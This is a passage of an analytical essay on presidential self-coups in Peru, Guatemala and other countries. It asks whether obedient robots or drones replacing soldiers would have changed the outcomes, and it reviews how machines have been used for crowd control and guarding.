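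A third dissolution adds a little to the comparison. On 30 September 2019, President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress, claiming that it had in effect refused his government a vote of confidence for the second time. Congress declared him suspended and named his vice president as interim president. The heads of the armed forces met Vizcarra that night and recognised him as their commander.

| | 1992 | 2019 | 2022 |
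|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | Disputed, later upheld by the Constitutional Court | None |
| Public view of the dissolution | Large majority in favour | Large majority in favour | 44 percent in favour, 53 percent against |
| Armed forces | Supported the president and closed Congress | Recognised the president | Refused to support the president |
| Result | President kept the new power | New congressional election | President removed and arrested the same day |

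The 2019 case makes it less likely that Peru's commanders had become unwilling, over 27 years, to let any president close Congress. It doesn't show whether they were following the law or public opinion, because Vizcarra had both a plausible legal argument and public support. Across the three cases, the commanders' choices match public opinion more closely than the law, but three cases are far too few to establish a rule.

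### The deaths after Castillo's removal

Vice President Dina Boluarte took the oath a little after 15:00 on 7 December. Castillo's supporters began protesting across the country, demanding his release and new elections. On 14 December, the government declared a 30-day national emergency, and a seventh person died of injuries from the demonstrations, according to AP's *A timeline of events in Peru since the president's ouster* (2022). The next day, soldiers in Ayacucho fired on protesters who were trying to storm the airport, and ten people died. At least 17 civilians died in Juliaca on 9 January 2023, when police fired on protesters. By early 2023, about 50 civilians had died in clashes with the security forces.

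The armed forces and police issued their joint statement rejecting Castillo only eight days before the shooting in Ayacucho, so a general reluctance to use violence can't explain their refusal. It depended on who was giving the order and on what authority. The commanders treated Boluarte as the lawful president, though the legality of Castillo's removal is disputed. The United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found in June 2026 that Congress had brought the removal vote forward without the required signatures or notice to Castillo, but a Lima court ruled that its opinion was not binding (Infobae, *Se frustra sesión de la Corte Suprema*, 2026).

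The people who refused Castillo were mostly not the people who shot protesters. A few generals in Lima turned him down, while soldiers and police in the southern highlands did most of the shooting. Ordinary police officers never received his order to clear Congress, so nobody knows whether they would have obeyed it. They might have treated legislators more gently than they treated poor protesters far from the capital.

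Castillo's self-coup failed before anyone's aversion to violence could obstruct it, so machines without that aversion would not have removed what stopped him. Even if the machines were designed to obey only the lawful president, someone would have had to decide whose orders counted during the roughly three hours between his speech and Boluarte's oath.

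## Guatemala 1993: a self-coup obeyed at first and reversed within days

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala began his self-coup in a much stronger position than Castillo. When Serrano read his decree on radio and television at 7:15 a.m. on 25 May 1993, his defence minister, General José Domingo García Samayoa, was beside him, and police had already closed off Congress. Soldiers and police did most of what Serrano wanted for several days, but the army removed him on 1 June.

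Serrano's party had won only 18 of roughly 115 seats in Congress. *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change* (Cameron 1998), which compares self-coups in Peru, Guatemala and Russia, reports that he bought support in Congress with government money and that legislators began threatening to impeach him unless he met their growing demands. By May 1993 his alliance in Congress had collapsed and students were fighting riot police. The day before the coup, a citizens' group asked the state auditor to investigate his sudden wealth. Copying what Fujimori had done a year earlier, Serrano set out to close Congress, rule by decree, and have voters elect an assembly to rewrite the constitution.

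### What the enforcers did

Hernández-Pico's article *Guatemala*, published soon afterwards in a Salvadoran university journal, gives the fullest day-by-day account. At about six in the morning, security forces blocked the gates of Congress and surrounded the Supreme Court. Unlike in Seoul, there was no struggle at the doors. Serrano's decree suspended 46 articles of the constitution and dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. He swore in new Supreme Court judges within days. According to Martínez's article *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, finished just after the crisis ended, members of Congress met in threes in bars and hotels because larger meetings needed a permit.

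The arrests went less well. Police surrounded the homes of the presidents of Congress and the Supreme Court, and that of Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, who investigated abuses by the state and had often criticised the army. He escaped over the rooftops and gave a newspaper interview. On 2 June, Amnesty International's *Further information on UA 172/93* (1993) still named all three men and the acting attorney general in an appeal about threats to human rights.

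None of these accounts shows whether the police let de León escape or forgot to watch the roof. The police may also no longer have had orders to pursue him. Several ambassadors visited Serrano that morning to protest, and by ten o'clock the printed decree no longer suspended the ombudsman's office. Six days later de León denounced Serrano outside the presidential palace, and nobody arrested him.

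Tanks guarded the entrances to the national university and the roads out of the capital. Soldiers went through poor neighbourhoods and forcibly recruited more than 1,000 young men, according to Martínez. But there was no curfew, and police used only mild force against Supreme Court employees who protested when the new judges took their oaths. Hernández-Pico takes this restraint as a sign that the army was hesitating. It could also mean that nobody had ordered anything harsher, since the protests in the first week came mostly from leaders of organisations rather than large crowds.

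Censorship was the most effective part of the self-coup. Police surrounded the daily newspapers, and none published normally the next day. Radio stations played the same marimba, mambo and jazz for three days, interrupted by government announcements. A television channel broadcast an interview that de León gave from hiding, and the government cut its signal. The newspaper *Siglo Veintiuno* printed an edition with the headline "Serranazo", but police seized most of the copies. People smuggled some newspapers out under their clothes and photocopied them. To stop similar sharing today, a government would have to shut down mobile networks.

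Neither Martínez nor Hernández-Pico mentions a unit that refused an order. Serrano's enforcers occasionally failed, perhaps sometimes on purpose, but they gave him control of the buildings and most of the news. Machines would have added little in the first days, apart from catching de León.

### What went wrong for Serrano

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Serrano announces his decree, and the United States suspends aid |
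| 25 or 26 May | The Constitutional Court declares the decree void |
| 26 May | The electoral tribunal refuses to call an election |
| 29 May | A mission from the Organization of American States (OAS) meets Serrano |
| 31 May | De León and others protest outside the palace, and Serrano says on television that he will not resign |
| 1 June | The army removes Serrano |
| 2 June | Vice President Gustavo Espina claims the presidency, but Congress lacks a quorum to swear him in |
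| 4 June | The Constitutional Court rules Espina ineligible and gives Congress 24 hours to elect a president |
| 5 June | Congress elects de León |

The Constitutional Court ignored its dissolution and annulled the decree. It had no troops, so its ruling could only take effect if someone chose to enforce it. Bologna argues in *Los autogolpes en America Latina*, a study of the Guatemalan case, that the army based its demand for Serrano's departure on this ruling. The electoral tribunal did more immediate damage to Serrano's plan. Its five members unanimously refused to organise a vote until the full constitution was back in force. Fujimori had used elections to make his self-coup look legitimate, and Serrano now had nobody credible to run one.

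The United States also warned that it might oppose international loans and withdraw the low tariffs it gave many Guatemalan goods. European governments suspended aid. Marxists Internet Archive's *Central America After Reaganism*, an article from a partisan magazine, puts the sums at about $50 million in American aid for the year and $100 million from Europe. The army itself had less American money to lose than these totals suggest. Washington had been withholding about $11 million in military aid since December 1990 over human rights abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Guatemala*, a review of events in 1993.

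Exporters had more to fear. Hernández-Pico writes that business owners expected clothing and assembly plants to move to neighbouring countries, and fruit, vegetable and flower growers to lose their tariff advantages. The main business federation soon came out against the coup. The Los Angeles Times article *Business Leaders Come to Guatemala’s Rescue* (1993) describes how executives set up committees, sent people to talk to the army and the American embassy, and cautiously brought in trade unions. Meanwhile, students, indigenous groups, Catholic bishops and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Rigoberta Menchú organised their own opposition.

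The OAS mission also met five generals, including García Samayoa. They listened in silence as the OAS secretary-general told them that the organization would accept only a full return to the constitution, and that Guatemala would otherwise face political and economic sanctions. Soon afterwards, García Samayoa said the country had to return to constitutional normality as soon as possible. Bologna considers the mission the decisive factor.

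In the early hours of 1 June, Serrano gathered about a hundred legislators and party leaders and tried to win them over. Some said he offered them up to $30,000 each, along with government jobs. Later that day, the army removed him under a deal its commanders had made with business leaders. He never formally resigned.

### How far to trust the people involved

Guatemala has no trial record comparable to those from Seoul and Brasília, because Serrano took asylum in Panama. The president of the Constitutional Court, Epaminondas González Dubón, might have been an important witness, but gunmen killed him outside his home less than a year after the self-coup, according to the Central American magazine Envío. Much of what is known about the private meetings therefore comes from people who were trying to gain or keep power.

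García Samayoa is the least reliable of them. He stood with Serrano on 25 May, announced Serrano's removal on 1 June, and told the country that Espina had offered to resign. Espina said the next day that he had never resigned. García Samayoa then called his statement about Espina a mistake and declared Espina's presidency a "done deal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemala in Turmoil as Presidency Deal Unravels* (1993).

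De León dismissed García Samayoa a day after taking office. Human Rights Watch says he did so because García Samayoa had supported the coup behind the scenes, and that García Samayoa's successor lost the job for the same reason. The Independent reported that De León told reporters he had acted only because of "some confusing events", though he had good reason to be tactful as a new president with no soldiers of his own.

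Participants also tended to credit their own side. The business leader who described the rescue to the Los Angeles Times used flowcharts and a steel pointer, as though the outcome had followed a plan. But the plan had included Espina's resignation, and when he refused to resign, the people who had negotiated it complained that the army had cheated them. American officials suggested that their pressure had hastened Serrano's fall. Amnesty International's *Extrajudicial executions persist under government of former Human Rights Procurator* (1994) credits an alliance of popular groups, business and more moderate officers.

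It is still unclear who started the coup. Hernández-Pico thinks hardline officers probably pushed Serrano into it because they wanted a free hand against the guerrillas and the protesters. Martínez says the idea was Serrano's and that the army went along because it had little to lose. Serrano told foreign ambassadors that the officers were tired of the unrest and that he had convinced them to act. His account is closer to Martínez's, but he gave it while trying to save himself.

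The court's ruling, the tribunal's refusal, Serrano's television appearances and the failed session of Congress are much more certain because they happened in public. Either interpretation of the army's role should rest mainly on these events.

### Did the army bring Serrano down, or abandon a lost cause?

Serrano stayed in office for about six days after the Constitutional Court annulled his decree and Washington cut off aid. On 31 May he was still telling the country that he would not resign. His presidency ended a day later, when the army withdrew its support. This sequence supports the view that the army's withdrawal decided the outcome, and that a force unable to withdraw its support might have kept him in power.

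Foreign pressure also had limited effect in Peru and Haiti. It made Fujimori agree to elect a new Congress after his self-coup, but he kept the army's support and stayed in office. Haiti's army overthrew the elected president in 1991 and, by Bologna's account, was still choosing the country's provisional president in May 1994. Martínez writes that Serrano did not fear sanctions because pressure on Peru and Haiti had achieved nothing.

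Other facts suggest that the army was reacting to a coup that had already failed. On 29 May, while the generals still publicly supported him, Serrano showed the ambassadors a draft agreement that he said he was negotiating with the opposition. It would have restored the suspended rights within eight to ten days of ratification. When the OAS mission asked whether he would step down, he said yes, if he would not be prosecuted for political reasons and could run for president again. He probably would not have offered so much after four days if he had been confident of his position.

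The army's behaviour also fits this view. It had accepted the closing of Congress, and García Samayoa made his remark about constitutional normality only after the generals had heard the OAS threaten sanctions. Human Rights Watch says the American response led business and some officers to oppose the coup. There is little reason to think the army would have removed Serrano that week without the economic and legal pressure.

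But the army was divided, which Cameron lists among the causes of the self-coup's failure. Pressure from abroad may have settled an argument officers were already having. Hernández-Pico reports that the army transferred 20 military intelligence officers during the crisis, though he doesn't say which side they were on.

The two interpretations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Economic and legal isolation gave the generals a reason to abandon Serrano, and their decision ended his presidency. Economic isolation can also bring down a government slowly, through unpaid salaries and closed factories, but one week was too short for that. Isolation worked quickly in Guatemala because officers could foresee this damage and act before it happened.

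### Espina's three days with the army behind him

Vice President Espina's bid for the presidency also failed, despite the army's support. He claimed the office on 2 June with the defence minister's backing, but only 44 of the 116 members of Congress attended the session to swear him in. The next day, between 20,000 and 30,000 people marched through the capital. On 4 June, state employees went on strike, while most private-sector workers went to their workplaces but did not work. The Constitutional Court then ruled against Espina, and he gave up his claim.

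The generals endorsed Espina but did not close Congress again or clear the streets for him. His failure seems to show that the army's endorsement alone was not enough to make someone president, but it doesn't show what would have happened if soldiers had been willing to enforce his claim. Hernández-Pico thinks the organisers prevented violence that would have given the army an excuse for a harsher coup, so the generals may have held back partly because they lacked a pretext.

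Espina's failure does show a problem that obedient force could not have fixed. Soldiers or machines could have locked members of Congress out or dragged them in. They could also have forced every worker to report to work, but private-sector workers were already doing so.

### Full replacement is the only version to test

No government could have used drones or AI to enforce a self-coup in 1993. The Predator, the American drone that later carried missiles, first flew in 1994, and no army had a robot that could guard a gate or detain a person. Guatemala's surveillance was manual. Two months before the coup, de León had found a military intelligence office in the basement of the main post office, with thousands of opened letters in sacks. The country had an army of 43,000 and about 14,000 police, according to a human rights report in an archive kept by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency.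 A scenario in which machines replaced even part of that force would have to change most of the facts of 1993.

The case can therefore test only full replacement by machines under Serrano's personal control. Marxists Internet Archive's *Guatemala*, another partisan magazine article, argues that no Guatemalan president had controlled the army for 39 years. If that is even roughly right, Serrano would have lost any robots belonging to the army when he lost the army's support.

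With an automated force that reliably carried out his orders, Serrano would very likely have stayed in power after 1 June. Machines could have arrested de León, kept the newspapers closed and defended the palace against the generals. Serrano could also have replaced the electoral tribunal, as he had replaced the Supreme Court, and ordered its new members to hold the election he wanted.

Winning an honest vote would have been harder. Serrano was encouraged by the municipal elections of 9 May, in which his party won about 38 percent of the vote. But turnout was only 30 percent, so his party had the votes of about 11 percent of the electorate (0.38 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11). He could have rigged the result, but foreign governments would then have had little reason to restore aid or trade, and the currency was falling sharply during the crisis. Unless Guatemala could make its own machines and spare parts,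 it would also have had to import them, so foreign governments could have weakened the force directly.

Obedient force could probably have kept Serrano in power for months despite legal and economic isolation, and Haiti's example suggests it might have done so for years, but it could not have ended the isolation. Fujimori eased the pressure by holding elections that many Peruvians were willing to vote in, and he had far more public support than Serrano. Serrano would more likely have ended up like Haiti's generals, holding the government buildings while the country got poorer.

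## Comparisons across many self-coups, and leaders who used substitute forces

Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, so any general statement about why self-coups fail rests on at most nine cases. That includes Chin and Wright's own finding that military and party elites defect. Their dataset had not yet been published at the time, so readers could not check how they had coded each case.

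### Two very different success rates

In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) found a much lower success rate for democracies. They started from the Cline Center's coup records, recoded some of them, and identified 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021. Dictators succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, leaders of presidential democracies in 2 of 7, and leaders of parliamentary democracies in 2 of 2.

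The two counts differ mostly in the number of successes. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count five failures in democracies, close to Chin and Wright's count of at most nine. But they count only four successes, while Chin and Wright must have at least 37. Different definitions of democracy may explain part of the gap. The definition of a self-coup probably explains more, because Pion-Berlin and colleagues require a leader to coerce another branch of government, or threaten to.

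Chin and Wright include a wider range of cases. Over half of the attempts on their list targeted courts or legislatures, but around 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's, and about one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution, as Serrano tried to do. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common. A leader can often do these things with the help of prosecutors, election officials and a friendly party, so many of the successes on this longer list may never have tested whether soldiers would obey.

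Serrano, Castillo and Yoon all tried to close a legislature, and Bolsonaro's draft decrees targeted a court. The lower rate is the better guide to attempts like these, though it is rough because it rests on only seven cases. It suggests that an elected president who tries to shut down another branch of government usually fails, even when his human enforcers have no special reason to resist him.

Other researchers define self-coups differently. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own research and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, nearly five times as many as Pion-Berlin and colleagues found over roughly the same years. He excluded another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. He notes that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. Powell and Thyne's list doesn't resolve this disagreement, because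 it covers only attempts to unseat the sitting executive.

About a third of the self-coup attempts Chin and Wright studied took place in the decade before they wrote. They suggest that democracies have become less ready to punish coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade, and that politics has become more centred on individual leaders. Self-coups became more common before any government had robots that could enforce one.

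### Does the army decide, or follow?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates the self-coups that succeed from those that fail. They discuss nine countries with at least minimally democratic governments, and the pattern holds in almost every case.

| | Self-coup succeeded | Self-coup failed |
|---|---|---|
| Military backed the leader | Pakistan, Peru (1992), Uruguay | El Salvador |
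| Military did not back the leader | None | Ecuador, Gambia, Guatemala, Indonesia, United States |

If military backing were unrelated to the result, the chance that all three successes would be among the four leaders with backing would be 4 in 84, or about 5 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with so few cases.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele entered the assembly with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He gave the members a week to approve it and threatened to dissolve the assembly. A few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. The soldiers had done as he asked, so replacing them with machines would not have helped him.

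The label "did not back the leader" covers several kinds of behaviour. In Guatemala, soldiers and police enforced Serrano's decree for days before the army removed him. In the United States, a civilian crowd stormed the Capitol, and the National Guard eventually helped to clear it. Ecuador's President Lucio Gutiérrez kept the army's support when he tried to remove the whole Supreme Court in 2005. Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later, and the military abandoned him only when he refused to leave, then escorted him out of the palace.

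Ecuador therefore raises the same question as Guatemala, whether the army caused the leader's fall or responded to one it already expected. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue for the first view against the political scientist Gretchen Helmke. She argues that a president weighs the risk that the branch he attacks will punish him, and that he loses office if it does. They object that an army can prevent the punishment by backing the president. Peru in 1992 supports them, since Congress voted Fujimori out and the generals ignored the vote. In Ecuador, however, the vote came before the army acted and seems to have influenced its decision.

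How well machines would protect a president depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If a vote or court ruling brings him down mainly by persuading soldiers to stop obeying, machines that ignore votes and rulings would protect him. If it also works in other ways, such as through resignations, lost aid or a divided party, they would protect him only partly.

### When soldiers desert a government

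Much larger datasets cover how governments respond to mass uprisings. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan also reported that nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

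That figure is probably a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because campaigns without defections could then have succeeded at most about 2 percent of the time (1 ÷ 46), and many nonviolent campaigns won without any defections. The association is still very large when read as a ratio of odds. A campaign with a 20 percent chance of success has odds of 0.25, and multiplying those by 46 gives odds of 11.5, or a 92 percent chance.

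Causation probably runs in both directions between soldiers' defections and a government's fall. Soldiers who refuse to fire make it harder for a government to survive, but soldiers also have good reason to leave a government that is about to fall. If every defection came after the government had already lost, the association would look just as strong, but replacing the soldiers would not change the outcome. The data record only whether defections happened at any point in a campaign, so they cannot show which came first.

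Defection can also coincide with other things that help a campaign succeed. A large movement that draws people from every class and region is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and to shut down the economy. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove the family ties, but it would not get striking workers back to their jobs.

These campaigns typically lasted months or years, whereas Yoon's martial law lasted six hours and Castillo's attempt lasted two. A mass movement had little time in either case to wear down the army's loyalty. Guatemala is a closer match, because its officers had a week to watch the country turn against Serrano.

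### Guards, foreign troops and a second army

The closest historical parallel to automated enforcement is a substitute force, such as a presidential guard outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call it counterbalancing when a ruler divides his security forces in this way so that they check one another.

*How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, uses data she collected on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She finds that counterweights make coups against a ruler more likely to fail, because the second force has its own reasons to resist the plotters. But they do not make officers less likely to try, and creating a new counterweight raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers see a rival taking their money and status, and they may act before it grows strong. A coup that meets armed resistance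 can also turn into a civil war.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) likewise treats military retaliation as a serious danger for dictators who split their forces, and argues that their success depends on timing. A robot unit under a president's personal control would split the forces in this way, and the army would have time to react while he built it.

Such a force might be most useful for protecting the leader himself. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent. Guarding one man takes far fewer people than governing a capital. Yoon's guards held off his arrest for one morning in January 2025, while Castillo's escort delivered him to the police.

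De Bruin's findings fit Guatemala best, because the army removed Serrano. A loyal second force might have resisted the army. Congress removed Castillo, a court removed Yoon, and Bolsonaro's term ran out, so protection against a military coup would have helped them much less.

#### Ghana, Libya and Bahrain

President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a separate guard regiment that answered to him. Army officers resented its better treatment, and its existence was one of the grievances that turned the army against him. In February 1966, while Nkrumah was travelling in Asia, the army and police overthrew him. The guard stayed loyal and fought at his official residence for several hours, but it had too few soldiers and surrendered.

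Muammar Gaddafi lasted longer in Libya. When an uprising began in February 2011, many army units in the east changed sides. Gaddafi relied on better-armed brigades under trusted commanders, one of them led by his son Khamis, and on some foreign fighters. These forces retook several towns and had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when French aircraft attacked them on 19 March. Rebels supported by NATO air power captured Tripoli in August. The substitute forces had made up for the loss of much of the regular army, and Gaddafi might have won if foreign powers had not intervened. But using these forces also meant fighting a war, which none of the four presidents seems to have planned for.

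Bahrain's monarchy survived mass protests in 2011. In February, large crowds, mainly from the country's Shia majority, occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital. On 14 March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered the country at the government's invitation. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and security forces cleared the roundabout on 16 March.

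Bahraini forces did the clearing, so this was not a clear success for substitute enforcers. The foreign units mainly guarded important sites, which freed local forces for other work, and their presence signaled that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall. The independent commission that later investigated the crackdown found no evidence that the foreign units had committed abuses.

Bahrain's Sunni ruling family had made its more important substitution years earlier, by largely keeping Shia citizens out of the army and police and recruiting Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. When the protests came, most of the men facing the crowd had few ties to it, and there was no large-scale mutiny. Such a force seems closer to what an automated one would offer a ruler than the troops who crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia. It also took decades to build, in a state where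 no elected parliament could stop it.

None of these three cases was a self-coup by an elected president. Nkrumah and Gaddafi already ruled without effective checks, and Bahrain's king had inherited his position. All three were defending power they had, whereas Yoon and Serrano needed enforcers to take power from institutions that many officers considered legitimate.

Substitutes also differ from machines in that mercenaries can run away, guards can bargain for more money, and a foreign government can call its troops home. Machines would remove some of these weaknesses, so a substitute force that collapsed because its members deserted is weak evidence against automation. Nkrumah's fall in Ghana is better evidence that machines might not save a president, because his guard did fight for him but the army was stronger.

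### The attempts that never happened

Leaders choose when to attempt a self-coup, and this distorts every success rate given so far. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that coups in general are rarely attempted and often succeed because plotters tend to act only when their chances look good. The recorded attempts are therefore not a random sample of the situations in which someone wanted power.

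Presidents have a strong reason to be selective about attempting self-coups, because those who fail usually lose office. According to Chin and Wright, only one elected leader held on for more than a year after a failed self-coup. Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic did so after the flawed election of 1994, but he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand. Others lost office quickly, including Dumarsais Estimé, whom Haiti's army overthrew in May 1950.

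An example with invented numbers shows how much this can hide. Suppose 100 presidents would like to close their legislatures, and the army would obey in 40 of the countries and refuse in the other 60. Each president judges his own army correctly nine times in ten, and tries only if he expects it to obey.

| | Army would obey | Army would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| President tries | 36 | 6 |
| President does not try | 4 | 54 |

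A researcher would find 42 attempts, of which 36 succeeded (86 percent). The army's unwillingness would have protected 60 legislatures, but in 54 of those cases nobody would have noticed because no attempt was made. Seeing only the six failures, she might conclude that armies rarely stop a president. If all 100 presidents had machines that could do the army's work, the number of successful self-coups could rise from 36 towards 100, even if the success rate hardly changed.

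Some of the hidden cases leave traces. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events of all kinds between 1945 and early 2026. About 24 percent of them (281) are conspiracies that, like Bolsonaro's, never became attempts. But a conspiracy enters the records only if someone discovers it, and a president who privately decides that his generals would refuse has not conspired with anyone. Brazil is unusual because the president sounded out his commanders and they later described the conversations to the police. If Freire Gomes had kept quiet, December 2022 might have looked like part of a tense but ordinary change of government.

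### From many cases to four

In the nine-country comparison, three of the four leaders with military backing succeeded, and none of the five without it did. That difference overstates how much an obedient automated force would have helped Serrano or Castillo, because armies choose whom to back and often choose leaders who are already strong. When the generals backed Fujimori in 1992, he also had broad public support, which helped to persuade them. Machines would have supplied the force without that support.

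The four presidents are also a poor sample of future ones because they were selected for having failed. Most leaders who attempt a self-coup have probably judged their support correctly, and these four mostly had not. Chin and Wright call it very unusual that Yoon seemingly acted without the prior support of his own party's leaders. A president who bought machines to carry out a self-coup would probably prepare more carefully than Yoon or Castillo did, so evidence that machines would not have saved those two applies less to such a president.

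South Korea fits the general pattern least well. GIGA writes that scholars agree a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces, but that Yoon failed despite having loyalists in key commands. On this reading, military support is necessary but not sufficient. According to the court record, however, his support at the top did not extend to all the colonels and soldiers who had to act. A dataset with one column for "the military" can't capture this difference between ranks, which is where machines might have made a difference.

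38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) calls Yoon's decree a black swan, an event that hardly anyone foresaw, and sensibly argues that the facts of a particular case should lead scholars to revise their general models. For South Korea, the hour-by-hour evidence deserves more weight than the average of 31 or 46 other attempts. Guatemala has no trial record, so analysis of that case has to rely more on comparison with Ecuador and Peru.

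Chin and Wright count two earlier South Korean power grabs, by Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980, as successful self-coups. They attribute Yoon's failure partly to the decades of democracy since 1987. The army, the parties, the courts and the public all changed over those decades, and machines could have replaced only the army.

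## The field record of machines: guarding buildings and controlling crowds

Yoon's enforcers had about two and a half hours to stop the vote in Seoul. They would have had to keep out or remove at least 40 of the 190 lawmakers who took part, because 151 votes were enough to end martial law. The lawmakers had a legal right to enter the building, where staff and journalists were moving around and television cameras were running. Shooting people would have emptied the chamber but might also have ended Yoon's presidency.

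A force given this job has to deter people from approaching, scatter those who gather, block the doors, and remove anyone inside who refuses to leave. By late 2026, police forces and armies had often used machines to deter and scatter people. They had used them much less often to block doors, and almost never to remove people who resisted.

### Scattering crowds from the air

In March 2018, Israeli forces began using small drones to drop tear gas on Palestinians protesting near the fence between Gaza and Israel. The gas often made people scatter, but the crowds came back, and the protests continued in most weeks until December 2019. Israel still used soldiers with rifles. A United Nations commission of inquiry found that 189 Palestinians died at the protests in 2018, 183 of them from live ammunition. Israel said its soldiers fired to stop people from breaking through the fence, so its commanders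 evidently did not trust gas to stop them.

Police in the Indian state of Haryana flew similar drones in February 2024 against farmers marching to Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. The farmers had reached Shambhu, on the border with Punjab. Some flew kites to snag the drones, and officials in Punjab complained that the drones had crossed into their state. The march stopped at Shambhu, where farmers camped for about 13 months. But the police had also blocked the highway with concrete, barbed wire and lines of officers, so the drones were at most a minor reason the march stopped.

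The closest parallel involving legislators is Peru in 1992, when tear gas drove them back from their session. A drone could have dropped that gas, but Fujimori would still have needed soldiers to hold the building. In Seoul, drones might have made the soldiers' work easier by thinning the crowd at the gates. The drones would have affected lawmakers, aides and reporters alike, and the lawmakers already inside would have stayed there.

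Armed ground robots can frighten people away without firing. A source in NC13, a Ukrainian unit that fights with ground robots, told AFP that Russian soldiers had repeatedly mistaken a robot attack for an infantry assault and abandoned their positions, according to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by CEPA, an American policy institute, also describes a psychological effect when a machine advances while firing. The Russian soldiers had good reason to think the machines would kill them. The lawmakers who climbed the Assembly's walls presumably did not expect the police to shoot, and a robot would have deterred them only if they had expected worse from it.

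### Guarding a line or a door

South Korea tried armed sentry robots long before Yoon's presidency. In 2010, its army installed two on trial in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between North and South Korea. Each robot, built by Samsung Techwin, had a machine gun, heat and motion sensors, and a loudspeaker for challenging intruders. Officials said that a soldier in a command centre would decide whether to fire, though outside writers have disputed whether the robots could also fire by themselves. There is no public report that they ever shot anyone.

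The zone is an easy place to use such a machine because almost nobody is allowed there. A sensor that detects a person at night has probably found an intruder. At the door of a parliament, the same sensor would detect hundreds of people who are allowed to be there, and someone would still have to distinguish them from intruders.

In 2022, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli army had installed two remotely operated turrets in a more crowded place, above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the occupied West Bank. They could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped track targets, and soldiers decided when to shoot. Residents said the turrets had fired on young people throwing stones. This is perhaps the nearest real example of a machine guarding a fixed point with weapons meant not to kill. But a turret can only make it painful to pass, not physically stop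 anyone, and soldiers were close by to deal with people who came through anyway.

Relying on remote weapons can also leave a barrier weak if too few soldiers are there to back them up. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to knock out cameras, communications equipment and remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence before its fighters broke through. The comparison is limited because lawmakers and their aides would not have had explosives.

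The longest known defence of a position by a robot took place in eastern Ukraine in 2025. According to the Third Army Corps, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps's NC13 unit, said only the robot was present. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

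BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* also reports that the vehicle fired when command and observation posts requested it. An operator controls it from a tablet. The vehicle's software has one mode that flags any movement and another that looks for enemy soldiers. Spotting was therefore automated, but a person still decided each use of force.

The claim comes from the unit that carried out the mission, and the word "held" may be too strong. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports both his view and the unit's claim. Even if the claim is accurate, the robot kept people away by firing a machine gun at them, which would have been a massacre at the National Assembly.

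Civilian guard robots do not shoot, and they have achieved much less. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 until early 2024. It recorded video and could connect passengers to a person by intercom, but it could not use the stairs, and officers usually accompanied it. Bloomberg's *South Korea exploring using Hyundai robots as army numbers fall* mentions that the four-legged robot Spot has patrolled Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. Spot can tell a guard that somebody is at the door, but the guard still has to keep that person out.

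### Moving a person who resists

The Ukrainian unit NC13 says that in the summer of 2025 it became the first to take prisoners in an assault without infantry. Ukrainian infantry had already tried twice to storm the Russian position and failed, and soldiers had died. The unit then sent four ground robots, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives. The first blew up the entrance, and the second drove up to it and stopped. TAG24, citing the brigade's statement, reports that the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. They then obeyed orders from a pilot miles away.

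Kottasová and colleagues say the claim to be first is hard to corroborate. A few other surrenders have followed. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their arms during one winter because of uncrewed systems. His figure does not separate ground robots from aerial drones.

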